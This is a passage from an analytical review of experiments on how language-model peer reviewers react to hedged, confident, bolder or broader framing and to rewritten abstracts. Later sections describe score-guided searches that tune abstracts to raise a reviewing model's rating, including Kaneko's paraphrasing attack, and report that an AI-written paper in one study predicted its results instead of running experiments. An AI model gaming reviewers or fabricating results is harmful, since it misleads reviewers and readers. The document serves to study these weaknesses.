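| Remove boosters from the confident version (from 3.2 to 1.4) | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add boosters to the cautious version (from 0.8 to 2.9) | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Added hedges lowered scores with all three models. The split for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39% against 6%, is almost the same as in the main comparison, although the program added only about half the number of hedges by which the two full rewrites differ. So hedges alone seem able to produce the whole effect. The penalty may also level off, with the first few dozen hedges in a paper accounting for most of it. The constant penalty per hedge assumed above would then be too simple.

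Removing boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that difference was modest. This is the most direct evidence on whether models reward boosters, and it indicates that they mostly do not.

Adding boosters to cautious text lowered scores with all three models, which is harder to interpret. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that a booster's effect depends on its context, and a sentence with both boosters and hedges does read oddly. Alternatively, inserting words by rule may make prose clumsier whatever the words are. GPT-5.5's scores changed about as much with 2 extra boosters per thousand words as with 6 extra hedges, which fits this explanation. If it is right, clumsiness also accounts for some of the penalty in the first row of the table. A control that inserted neutral words would show whether clumsiness is the cause. Clumsiness is less likely to affect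 the main comparison, because a capable model wove the hedges into the sentences there.

### Soundness, evidence and clarity

All six models also gave the confident versions higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence. As explained earlier, hedging could reasonably lower the significance score, but a drop in the soundness or evidence score is harder to justify.

Lower scores for cautious wording may be partly justified if hedging makes a method harder to follow, since a reviewer who cannot follow a method is right to doubt it. This could apply to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated the confident version clearer ten times as often as the cautious one, and to GLM 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with ratios of 5 and 2.1. It is less plausible for Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which showed no significant difference in clarity but still gave the cautious versions lower scores for soundness and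 evidence.

### Good papers, weak papers and reviewers that agree with people

The preference for confident wording was about as strong for papers that ICLR had accepted as for those it had rejected. GPT-5.5 rated the confident version higher for 20% of papers in both groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 44% of accepted papers and 37% of rejected ones, and Gemma 3 for 50% and 54%. The preference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and group, the exception being Gemini 3.5 Flash on rejected papers. Cautious wording can evidently lower a paper's score even when its results are strong. The harm falls on authors who hedge more than their competitors, because the ranking of papers might change little if everyone hedged equally.

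A model can agree closely with human reviewers and still be swayed by wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rescaled all ratings to a 0 to 1 scale and measured agreement as one minus the distance between two scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 against the average of a paper's human reviewers, compared with 0.835 for a human reviewer left out of that average, but it also had the highest preference ratio of the six models. A reviewer can score higher on this measure by staying near the middle of the scale, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did track quality to some extent. It rated the accepted paper higher in about 71% of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, counting ties as half.

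### Native-like English

Macharla Vasu and colleagues expected that fluent, varied English might also act as a signal of authority. But the overall rating hardly changed. Preference ratios for the native-like versions were between 0.9 and 1.3, and none were significant. Four of the six models rated the native-like versions slightly clearer, with ratios between 1.3 and 2.1, but their other sub-scores barely changed.

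For 126 papers, the team varied both how confident the prose was and how native-like the English was. All six models preferred confident, non-native-like prose to cautious, native-like prose more often than the reverse, four of them significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident version for 24% of papers and the cautious version for 4%. With confidence held constant, native-like English made a significant difference in one of 12 tests, which was for GPT-5.5 on confident papers. If native-like English had no real effect in any of the 12 tests and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 46%.

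The team kept the non-native-like versions grammatical, with a narrower vocabulary and plainer syntax, so the null result doesn't cover papers with actual errors. And because Claude Opus 5 wrote both versions, the comparison can't test for a preference for machine-written over human-written English. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a preference in *LLM-REVal*. They had a model write papers on the same keywords as real ICLR submissions, and their reviewing model preferred the machine-written paper in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%. They attribute this partly to style, because the machine's prose was more concise and used a more varied vocabulary. But the papers also differed in content, and the writing model had predicted its experimental results instead of running any experiments. Any such preference is also not universal, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash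 preferred the human originals to Claude Opus 5's confident rewrites.

### Other evidence on the asymmetry

A smaller experiment also found that caution costs points and boldness earns none. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, took 100 ICLR 2025 papers, a quarter of them rejected and the rest spread evenly over three grades of acceptance. They rephrased the key claims in a cautious, a neutral and a bold way and compared the ratings with those of the originals:

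| Version | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The neutral version controls for the effect of rewriting itself, and neither model's score for it changed significantly. Cautious wording lowered the scores from both models. Wang and colleagues say the bold versions scored nearly the same as the originals, which is fair for Gemini 2.5, but GPT 5.1 lowered its scores almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording. This suggests that GPT 5.1 penalizes departures from normal academic tone in either direction. It may also have lowered scores because some bold claims went beyond the results.

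The wording of novelty claims has a similar effect. In the rhetoric study, Li and colleagues found that cautious versions lost 0.35 points on average and assertive versions gained 0.19. Before these reviewing experiments, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reported that most models judging other models' output were biased against expressions of both certainty and uncertainty, and more strongly against uncertainty.

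### When qualifications earn points

One experiment points the other way. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to rewrite 77 single paragraphs from computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT, once just to polish them and once to address a reviewer's likely concerns. In the second version, the models added many qualifications, typically statements that a result does not by itself establish some broader conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then rated the paragraphs from 1 to 10. The versions written to address a reviewer's concerns scored 0.69 to 1.29 points higher overall, depending on which model had written them.

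Those versions differed in other ways too, so Liao and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.7, delete only the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph. Across 144 paragraphs, the overall score fell by 0.82 points and soundness by 1.12. The scores fell with both reviewing models and for all four writers. Deleting caution lowered scores more here than adding it did in any of the full-paper comparisons of confident and cautious versions.

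The two findings can both be true because the caution takes different forms. The cautious rewrites of full papers add "may" and "appears to" to claims of every kind, including plain descriptions of what the authors did. Liao and colleagues' qualifications are statements that the evidence does not support a particular conclusion. A reviewer could reasonably read hedges throughout a paper as doubt about the work, and a specific qualification as a sign that the authors have anticipated an objection.

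The set-up probably matters as well. Liao and colleagues' prompt defined soundness as how well the claims match the evidence in the paragraph itself. A single paragraph contains little evidence, so narrowing its claims is an easy way to improve the match, whereas a full paper includes the supporting experiments. Deletion also shortened the text, and the overall score fell by 0.41 points in the third of cases where Grok 4.7 removed the fewest words and by 1.24 points in the third where it removed the most, so some of the loss may come from missing content.

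The missing content was seldom important, though. Two doctoral students checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers. Both judged 36 redundant, meaning correct but adding nothing new for a careful reader, and only 16 warranted.

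## Claims of novelty, scope and strength of evidence

Hedges and boosters change single sentences, but authors also decide what to call new, how widely to say a result applies, and how prominently to present their best numbers. In their study of rhetoric, Li and colleagues varied these choices one at a time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in six ways, producing a favourable and an unfavourable version for each way. Five models then rated every version: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model reviewed each version once under ordinary conference instructions and once under stricter ones.

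### Six kinds of framing

The table gives the average change from the original's rating. The last column shows how many of the 120 papers scored higher in the favourable version than in the unfavourable one.

| Framing | Favourable / unfavourable version | Change, favourable | Change, unfavourable | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More / less emphasis on the reported comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 116 |
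| Novelty | Bolder / more cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 117 |
| Scope | Broader / tied to the tested settings | +0.14 | −0.29 | 113 |
| Contributions | Signposted / blended into the narrative | +0.19 | +0.05 | 79 |
| Technical register | More formal / plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 | 73 |
| Complexity of prose | Denser / simpler sentences and vocabulary | +0.02 | +0.01 | 62 |

The margins of error on these averages are between 0.07 and 0.1 points under either set of instructions. Evidence, novelty and scope clearly affect ratings more than the rest, and they are the only three for which the unfavourable version lowered the average rating. Listing contributions in ordinary prose does not seem to lower a paper's rating, although signposting the list would raise it a little.

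In the last row, which serves as a control, making the prose denser or simpler throughout a paper hardly changed the average score, so rewriting alone probably has almost no effect when averaged over these five reviewers. The 0.19-point gain from bolder novelty claims therefore looks real. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, by contrast, compared confident and cautious wording and found that confidence barely raised scores. The rewrites here were much heavier, and calling a method the first of its kind gives a reviewer a reason to raise the score, which adding "clearly" does not.

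Cautious novelty claims lowered scores nearly twice as much as bold ones raised them, and claims of narrow scope lowered scores about twice as much as claims of broad scope raised them. For strength of evidence, the gain and the loss were about equal.

An author could take too much hope from the figure of 117 papers out of 120. For each paper, Li and colleagues averaged 20 comparisons (two rewriting models, five reviewers and two sets of instructions), which cancels out most of the luck in single reviews. An author with only one review will often see no change, or a change in the wrong direction.

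### How many papers a shift of 0.2 represents

The reviewers used ICLR's scale (1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10), on which moving from 5 to 6 adds one point and every other step adds two. Over 120 papers, an average gain of 0.2 amounts to

120 × 0.2 = 24 points,

which is 24 papers moving from 5 to 6, or 12 papers moving from 6 to 8, after subtracting those that moved down.

The same change in average rating can therefore have very different effects on accept decisions. When Opus 4.8 rewrote papers to give more emphasis to the evidence, GPT-5.5's average rating under the ordinary instructions rose by 0.22, and its accept share (the share of ratings of 6 or more) rose from 50% to 70%, a net gain of 24 papers. Nearly all of the rise in its average came from papers that moved from 5 to 6. Qwen 3.5 Flash's average rose by 0.53 on the same rewrites, more than twice as much, but its accept share rose by only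 4 percentage points, or five papers. It had already accepted 89% of the originals, and most of the rise in its average came from papers in the accept range.

Across all reviewers and both sets of instructions, the accept share was higher for the favourable version than for the unfavourable one, by 13 percentage points when the framing concerned evidence, 12 when it concerned novelty and 9 when it concerned scope. Differences of that size would matter a great deal at a conference as selective as ICLR if the scores were used to decide which papers to accept.

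Individual decisions are much noisier than these averages suggest. Under the ordinary instructions, simpler prose moved 63 of about 1,200 ratings above the threshold and 59 below it, so about one decision in ten changed, with almost no net effect. More emphasis on evidence moved 94 above and 49 below.

### Reviewers that lower every score

Averages over five models hide large differences between them. The next table covers the ordinary instructions and averages over the two rewriting models:

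| Reviewer | Rating of originals | Bolder novelty | Cautious novelty | More emphasis on evidence | Less emphasis on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | +0.11 | −0.36 | +0.14 | −0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | +0.25 | −0.40 | +0.44 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | +0.33 | −0.38 | +0.43 | −0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.17 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.18 | −0.44 |

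Claude Sonnet 5 does not fit the general pattern. Under these instructions, its average rating fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of rewriting model, framing and direction, and rose by 0.02 in the other. Having a model sharpen a paper's novelty claims would on average have lowered its rating from Sonnet 5.

Even so, Sonnet 5 scored bolder novelty claims above cautious ones, as the other models did. Its average change over all 12 kinds of rewrite was −0.22 points. Relative to that average, rewrites with bolder novelty claims scored about 0.11 points higher and those with cautious claims about 0.26 points lower. So Sonnet 5 appears to respond to framing much as the other models do, while also giving rewritten text lower scores in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated rewrites below originals in the experiments on confident wording, where a different model had written them. Neither study can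 show what about the rewrites lowered their scores.

GPT-5.5's ratings changed least, with a gap of 0.16 points between bold and cautious novelty claims, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5 mini. This may be because GPT-5.5 could check more of the claims. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of language-model reviewers, argues that judging novelty properly requires comparing the claimed contributions with earlier work. It retrieves related papers and grades each comment on novelty by whether those papers support or contradict it. Li and colleagues gave their reviewers no search tools, so each reviewer had only the manuscript and what it remembered from training. GPT-5 mini's training data end in May 2024, more than a year before authors submitted these papers, while GPT-5.5's run to December 2025.

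There is little evidence for this explanation. GPT-5.5 is also the more capable model, and its training data may include the papers themselves, either of which could explain its smaller gap. Sonnet 5 has the most recent training data of the four models whose cutoff Li and colleagues report, but its gap was 0.37, well above GPT-5.5's. A better test would give the same reviewer a search tool for half of its reviews.

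### All six changes at once

Li and colleagues used a single prompt to request all six favourable framing changes at once. If the effects simply added up, the combined rewrites would raise ratings by the sum of the separate gains. Opus 4.8's combined rewrites raised ratings by 0.38 points on average, and GPT-5.5's by 0.03.

Both combined rewrites gained far less than the sum of the separate ones. Opus 4.8's six favourable rewrites gained about 1.28 points in total when it made them separately, and its evidence rewrites alone gained 0.44, more than its combined rewrites did. For GPT-5.5, the separate gains add up to 0.64. Li and colleagues advise treating this comparison as descriptive because they ran the combined rewrites as a separate batch, but the shortfall is too large for the batch difference to explain much of it.

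Some overlap is natural, because moving the main result into the first paragraph both emphasizes the evidence and signposts the contribution, and a reviewer can reward that only once. The combined prompt also contains warnings that the separate ones lack, to keep any qualification that "materially" defines a claim and not to let the account of the contributions become promotional. A model that follows these warnings closely will produce a milder rewrite, which may partly explain why GPT-5.5 gained so little.

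Sonnet 5's ratings also depended on which model wrote the rewrites. It raised its ratings by 0.19 for Opus 4.8's combined rewrites and lowered them by 0.12 for GPT-5.5's, so it doesn't rate all rewritten text lower.

Running the combined prompt again on its own output helped somewhat. On the second pass, Opus 4.8's gain rose from 0.29 to 0.41 under the ordinary instructions and from 0.46 to 0.62 under the strict ones. A third pass added little. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.08 and 0.15 after three passes.

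Li and colleagues also had the rewriting model review its first draft and then revise it using that review. This worked no better than a second pass without feedback, and slightly worse on average. The feedback came from the rewriting model, not from the reviewer whose rating counted, and the prompt told the model to tone down anything criticized as overstated in the review. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an author could achieve by tuning a paper to a known reviewer's scores.

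### Low scores that rose and high scores that fell

Papers with low first ratings scored higher after almost any rewrite, and papers with high first ratings scored lower. Regression to the mean must account for some of this. We can estimate how much because Li and colleagues rewrote every paper in both directions. The table shows the results for the evidence rewrites under the ordinary instructions. The midpoint is the average of the two score changes, and the gap is the difference between them.

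| First rating | More emphasis | Less emphasis | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | +1.05 | +0.78 | +0.91 | 0.28 |
| 5 | +0.21 | −0.17 | +0.02 | 0.38 |
| 6 | +0.41 | −0.11 | +0.15 | 0.53 |
| 8 | −0.19 | −0.67 | −0.43 | 0.48 |

Favourable framing cannot explain the midpoints, because half of each midpoint comes from unfavourable rewrites. Rewriting itself could explain them only if it helped weak papers and harmed strong ones, and there is little sign of that when Li and colleagues group the papers by human rating. The remaining explanations are chance in the first review and the limits of the scale.

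The formula for regression to the mean fits both ends of the table. The originals averaged 6.29 under these instructions, and those in the lowest group averaged 2.97. If lasting differences account for about 73% of the variance in ratings, the expected second rating is

6.29 + 0.73 × (2.97 − 6.29) ≈ 3.87

for the lowest group, and

6.29 + 0.73 × (8 − 6.29) ≈ 7.54

for the papers rated 8. The observed midpoints put them at 3.88 and 7.57. I.e. one plausible value for the share of luck reproduces the rise at the bottom and the fall at the top, with nothing left for rewriting to explain.

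This calculation is rough because it pools five reviewers with different habits and uses a value of 73% that was chosen to fit the data, not measured. It also wrongly predicts that papers rated 5 will rise by about a third of a point. This may be because the steps between ratings are uneven. A paper rated 5 gains one point when it moves up and loses two when it moves down, so equal numbers of moves in each direction produce a loss. The reverse is true for a paper rated 6. Reviewing the unchanged originals a second time would provide a measured value to use instead of 73%.

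The ratings also had a practical ceiling of 8. None of the originals received a 10, and papers first rated 8 almost never rose to 10. About a third of all first ratings under the ordinary instructions were 8s, so in practice these could only stay the same or fall.

Li and colleagues conclude that the difference in scores between favourable and unfavourable framing is clearest in the middle of the scale. The results for low-rated papers support this, though there are only 20 such papers. But for high-rated papers the difference is 0.48, almost as large as the 0.53 for papers rated 6, and the novelty and scope rewrites show the same pattern. Framing seems to affect the scores of high-rated papers about as much as those of borderline ones.

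Chance in the first review also makes it hard to say which papers are most susceptible. The reviewers ranked the papers in broadly similar order but hardly agreed on which ones gained from rewriting, with correlations between pairs of reviewers of about −0.1 to 0.2. Each reviewer's scores for all 12 rewrites of a paper are compared with its single review of the original, and different papers happen to get a harsh first review from each reviewer. We would expect correlations near zero from this alone, whether or not some papers really are easier to improve.

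### Stricter instructions

The obvious remedy is to tell the reviewer to ignore rhetoric, as the strict instructions in this study do. They tell the model to start from a rating of 3, to go higher only for concrete evidence, and to give no more than 3 if the paper does not adequately support its main claims. They also tell it to let better rhetoric affect mainly the presentation score, and not to reward "polished writing, confident framing, or strong claims" without technical support.

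The average rating of the rewrites fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers received a lower average. Among the originals, the share of accepts fell from 74% to 32%. This brought the models closer to human reviewers, who had given the same papers an average of 4.78. Under the ordinary instructions, all five models had scored the papers higher than the human reviewers did, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by almost three points. The ranking of the papers changed little.

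Sensitivity to framing did not fall. Li and colleagues report that the average change after rewriting was +0.003 points under the ordinary instructions and +0.020 under the strict ones. That comparison is less informative than it looks, because gains from favourable rewrites and losses from unfavourable ones cancel in the average. A reviewer that swung wildly in both directions would also score close to zero. The gap between the two directions is a better measure:

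| Framing | Gap, ordinary instructions | Gap, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |

None of the three gaps shrank, and the gap for evidence grew by more than half. The difference in acceptance rate between the two evidence versions rose from 9 to 17 percentage points.

Most of the growth in the evidence gap comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It rated nearly everything 8 under the ordinary instructions, which left its scores no room to rise. The strict instructions lowered its average to 6.46, and its gap grew from about 0.4 to 1.3. The gaps of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 widened less, and Qwen 3.5 Flash's narrowed slightly. Li and colleagues' conclusion that strictness has no consistent effect on sensitivity is therefore reasonable for individual reviewers. A harsher prompt could still leave a conference worse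 off, because it can expose a bias that inflated scores had hidden.

The instructions failed because they forbid the reviewer to reward strong claims that lack support, but the rewriting models were instructed to strengthen only supported claims. A reviewer that found the support in the paper would have no reason to withhold credit. The strict prompt also asks for concrete evidence, which directs the reviewer's attention to what the favourable evidence rewrites put first. The two prompts differ in several ways, including the starting point, the caps and the length of the review, so a shorter instruction that only warned against rhetoric might work differently.

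### What the rewriting models were free to change

These findings assume that both versions of a paper report the same science. A program locked some structures, but only the wording of the prompt protected the rest of the content. Li and colleagues call this protection a soft constraint.

The weak point is that the model told to broaden a claim also judges whether the evidence supports the broader version. The prompt for broader scope asks for claims that "sound more broadly applicable", within what the paper already supports. In the earlier example, the authors tested their classifier on two image datasets. A rewriting model might decide that this supports "improves image classification", but a careful specialist might disagree.

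Scope is difficult to treat as pure framing, because a broader claim is worth more if it is true. The review form lists narrow scope among the typical reasons for a 5, so a reviewer that lowers its rating for the narrow version is arguably following the form. But the form also lists claims stronger than the evidence as a reason for a 5, and broader wording still gained 0.14 points. Either the broader claims were supported or the reviewers did not check them closely.

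The two evidence prompts differ in more than tone. The favourable one includes an instruction to make clearer which method, baseline, metric and dataset each comparison involves. The unfavourable one includes instructions to add context and use a more measured tone, but none to improve clarity. Some of the 0.29-point gain may therefore be a fair reward for results that are easier to follow. The two novelty prompts are closer to being opposites, so the novelty gap, though slightly smaller, is probably the study's cleanest measure of the effect of framing.

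The evidence gap between the two directions was 0.77 points for Opus 4.8's rewrites and 0.41 for GPT-5.5's. Li and colleagues describe this as a stronger rhetorical contrast, but it could equally mean that Opus 4.8 changed the content more. Until specialists have checked a sample of each model's rewrites, the larger effects in this study deserve more suspicion than the smaller ones.

### Novelty claims in published abstracts

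Experiments on 120 machine-learning papers cannot show whether framing has the same effect in medicine or history. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked for such an association in 99,245 existing journal articles, without rewriting them. UK universities had submitted these articles to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national exercise in which expert panels grade research from one to four stars. Three ChatGPT models scored each article on the same scale from its title and abstract alone.

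To find novelty claims, they extracted the 30,303 most common three-word sequences from the abstracts and had a language model pick out 810 candidates. They then judged the candidates independently and kept the 282 that both of them accepted, such as "a novel approach" and "the first evidence". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one.

Abstracts with a novelty phrase scored higher in all four broad groups of subjects, by between 0.08 points (health and life sciences) and 0.11 (social sciences). The difference was concentrated in originality, which one of the models also scored separately. In health and life sciences, these abstracts scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. The negligible difference in rigour suggests that the phrases did not simply make an article seem better overall.

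These figures could still mean either that ChatGPT takes the authors' word that their work is new or that the authors are right. Because people who have found something new tend to say so, a scorer that recognised true originality would produce the same figures. Abstracts with several kinds of novelty claim scored highest for originality, which also fits both explanations.

Kousha and Thelwall tried to get round this by comparing ChatGPT's ranking of articles with the experts'. Articles with novelty phrases ranked higher under ChatGPT than under the expert scores in 33 of 34 subject areas, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. But the REF had deleted the scores of individual articles, so the researchers had to give every article its department's average score. If a department averages three stars but a few of its original articles deserve four, a perfectly accurate scorer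 would rank those articles higher than the department average does. If their abstracts mention novelty, the novelty phrases would then appear to have raised their rank. So this comparison can't separate bias from accuracy either, as Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge.

Length and topic may contribute too. A longer abstract has more room for a novelty phrase, and ChatGPT tends to score longer abstracts higher anyway. Among abstracts that claimed novelty, those containing "report the first" scored 0.35 points higher for originality than the others, while those containing "the first time" scored only 0.11 points higher. This difference may have more to do with the kinds of research that use each phrase than with the words. Rescoring the same abstracts with the phrases deleted would hold length, topic and true originality almost constant. It would also take little computation, since each review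 covers only a title and a paragraph.

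## Rewriting the abstract alone and rewriting the whole paper

Li and colleagues rewrote only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. An abstract may influence a model more than its length suggests. Kousha and Thelwall note that language models can judge research quality about as accurately from the title and abstract as from the full text. But a reviewer that has the full text can check the abstract against it, and if it does, a new abstract should make little difference.

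The main tests used 80 rejected papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half from Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written by AI systems. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini were the reviewers, and each wrote the new abstracts it reviewed.

### Three kinds of new abstract

The classifier that improved from 71% to 74% can serve as an invented example of the three kinds:

| Version | Text in the abstract |
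|---|---|
| Original | We propose a training method that improves image classifiers on two datasets. |
| Same meaning | This paper presents a training method that makes image classifiers more accurate on two datasets. |
| Free rewrite | Image classifiers often rely on misleading backgrounds. Our training method counters this and raises accuracy from 71% to 74% on two datasets. |
| Overclaiming | We introduce a new training method that overcomes a central weakness of image classifiers and reliably improves them on two datasets. |

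For the free rewrite, the model had both the original abstract and a summary of the whole paper, so it could add facts from the body.

Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each kind. In each round, the rewriting model proposed several abstracts, the reviewing model scored the paper with each of them, and the best abstract became the starting point for the next round. Most searches tried 20 abstracts. The team then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the winning version. The search used six reviews per candidate, so these eight appear to be new. Reusing the scores that picked the winner would have exaggerated its advantage.

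All three kinds of abstract raised ratings for some papers. Free rewriting succeeded most often and produced the largest gains with both reviewers, ahead of overclaiming. Its lead was clear with GPT 5.4 Mini and smaller with Gemini 3 Flash.

One reason may be that the overclaiming was mild. Li and colleagues describe these abstracts as exaggerating the contributions, but they instructed the model to avoid exaggeration and keep its claims in proportion to the evidence. The abstracts are closer to bolder statements of supported claims, so they provide little evidence about whether the reviewers would catch a false one.

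Free rewriting may have succeeded most often because it produced better abstracts. The instructions called for a clear statement of the problem, concrete contributions and specific methods, and they ruled out hype. Li and colleagues argue against this explanation because the free rewrites were slightly less predictable to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, than the originals were, which they interpret as slightly less fluent. But predictability is a poor measure of clarity, since "raises accuracy from 71% to 74%" is harder to predict than "improves accuracy" but tells the reader more.

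The versions with the same meaning avoid this problem only if they added nothing to the originals. A model checked that they were equivalent, but the same model had written them.

### From the successful papers to all papers

Li and colleagues report average gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, counting only successful papers. A paper counted as a success if its eight ratings with a new abstract were significantly higher than its eight with the original (one-sided test, 5% level). About 38% of papers succeeded with at least one of the three kinds of abstract.

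If the other 62% did not change on average, the mean gain over all papers was

0.38 × 1.31 ≈ 0.50 points

with Gemini 3 Flash, and

0.38 × 0.88 ≈ 0.33 points

with GPT 5.4 Mini. If those other papers in fact gained or lost 0.2 points on average, both estimates move by about 0.12 in the same direction.

A gain of 1.31 is still large for the papers that had it. Over eight reviews it totals about 10 points, equivalent to three or four reviews moving from 3 (reject) to 6 (borderline accept). Li and colleagues saw individual reviews make that jump.

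It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that a third of papers are easy to inflate and the rest are immune. Suppose that a new abstract truly added 0.5 points to every paper, and that single reviews had a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two averages of eight reviews would then have a standard deviation of

√(2/8) × 1 = 0.5 points,

and a paper would need an observed gain of about 0.8 to pass the test. Only the luckier papers would do so. About 26% would pass, with an average gain of 1.1 points, even though every paper had really gained the same 0.5.

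In this example, multiplying the success rate by the average gain gives only 0.29, because it counts the unsuccessful papers as zero. The estimates of 0.50 and 0.33 may be too low for the same reason. But they also use each paper's best result from three kinds of abstract, so an author who tried only one kind would probably gain less.

### Success rates and chance

Trying three kinds of abstract also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to succeed by chance. If new abstracts had no effect, each test would produce a false success at most 5% of the time, so at least one of the three would do so for at most 15% of papers, or 12 out of 80. The observed 38% is about 30 papers, far more than chance would plausibly produce, so some of the new abstracts must have raised scores.

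The looser success rate is much less informative. It counts any paper whose average rating rose at all with at least one of the three kinds of abstract, and it exceeded 60%. Li and colleagues take this to mean that most papers can get a better review this way. But if the original and the three new abstracts were all equally good, each would be equally likely to have the highest average, so at least one new abstract would beat the original up to three times in four. Ties would reduce that figure, as would any search that found nothing better and kept the original, but a rate just above 60% is still no evidence of an effect.

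Scores were easiest to raise for papers that the reviewing model had first rated below 4. More than half of these papers passed the significance test, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points. Of the papers first rated from 4 up to 7, fewer than 30% passed, and they gained about 0.75 points.

Regression to the mean probably explains less of this pattern than it did in the rhetoric study, because each starting score is an average of eight reviews. The rating scale is also uneven. One step up adds two points to a 3 but only one to a 5, so some of the extra gain for low-rated papers would appear even if they were no easier to move up a step.

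Li and colleagues also compared human-written and AI-written papers. Rewrites that kept the meaning and free rewrites both succeeded more often on the human-written papers. Among low-rated papers, overclaiming succeeded more often on the AI-written ones. One of the four groups contained only about 12 cases, so these differences need to be confirmed in a larger sample before anyone tries to explain them.

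### Other reviewers and longer papers

An author seldom knows which model will review a paper, or with what instructions. Li and colleagues therefore tested the winning abstracts on reviewers not used in the search. These included the larger models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, models from the other company, and the original reviewers with shorter or longer instructions. Significant successes were generally less common but still occurred, and free rewriting again worked best. This suggests that the searches found at least some features that raise scores across different reviewers.

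Li and colleagues add that the size of the gain among successful papers hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a gain only counts as significant above a minimum size, which depends mostly on how much the reviewer's ratings vary from run to run. Gains among successful papers will therefore look similar even if the abstracts work much less well on average. If Gemini 3 Flash's ratings vary more than other reviewers' do, this would also explain why gains were larger whenever it was the reviewer, whichever model wrote the abstract.

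The effect was weaker on 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications*. Li and colleagues tested only free rewriting on these papers, and the reviewers used the journal's criteria. With Gemini 3 Flash, scores rose significantly for 4 of the 20 papers, by an average of 0.66 points. With GPT 5.4 Mini, the score rose significantly for one paper, by 1 point. If the other papers' scores did not change, the average increase across all 20 was about 0.13 points with Gemini and 0.05 with GPT.

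A test with a 5% error rate produces one false success in 20 papers on average, so chance alone could explain the result for GPT 5.4 Mini. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is more convincing because four successes would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Li and colleagues say Gemini's success rate was comparable to its rate on conference papers. They must mean the rate for free rewriting alone, which implies that any single kind of abstract succeeded with far fewer than 38% of the conference papers.

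Li and colleagues suggest that the abstract mattered less in the journal papers because they were longer, so it made up only about 1.5% of the text. That is plausible, but these papers also differed in field and review form. The journal had also already accepted them, so they may have started with higher scores and had less room to rise.

### Paraphrases chosen from hundreds

In an earlier experiment, most of the gain came from using the reviewer's scores to guide the paraphrasing. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, paraphrased only the abstract and used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewers. On papers written for ICLR 2025, the average rating was 4.2 with the original abstract and 4.6 with paraphrases made without feedback from the reviewer. When a search used the reviewer's scores to guide about 250 paraphrases per paper, the average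 rose to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the paraphrasing model.

Even the small rise from 4.2 to 4.6 may be regression to the mean, because Kaneko kept only papers that the reviewing models had rated below half of the maximum score.

Testing the abstracts on reviewers that had not guided the search gives a fairer estimate of the gain. Averaged over five conferences with different scales, the original papers scored 2.7. Abstracts tuned to the same reviewer scored between 4.2 and 4.5, and abstracts tuned to a different reviewer scored between 3.2 and 3.8, so roughly a third to three fifths of the gain carried over. Luck in the search cannot have inflated the second reviewer's scores, because they were not used to choose the winning abstract, but the selection of low-scoring papers may still have inflated them.

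Kaneko also asked three doctoral students to compare 64 abstracts with their paraphrases, on a scale where 2 means exactly the same meaning and 1 a partly different one. The tuned paraphrases averaged 1.7 to 1.8, about the same as the untuned ones, so the search did not distort the meaning more than ordinary paraphrasing did. But an average of 1.7 still means that the meaning shifted slightly in a fair number of abstracts, and the ratings don't measure whether the search favoured shifts towards stronger claims.

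### Exaggeration without a search

*Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested overclaiming directly by having a model exaggerate the contribution, novelty and impact of 300 ICLR 2024 papers, again changing only the abstract. Seven reviewing systems rated the rewritten papers: two general models (Qwen3 and GPT-4o mini), three models specially trained to review, and two systems that divide the work among several model calls. All are older or smaller than today's leading models.

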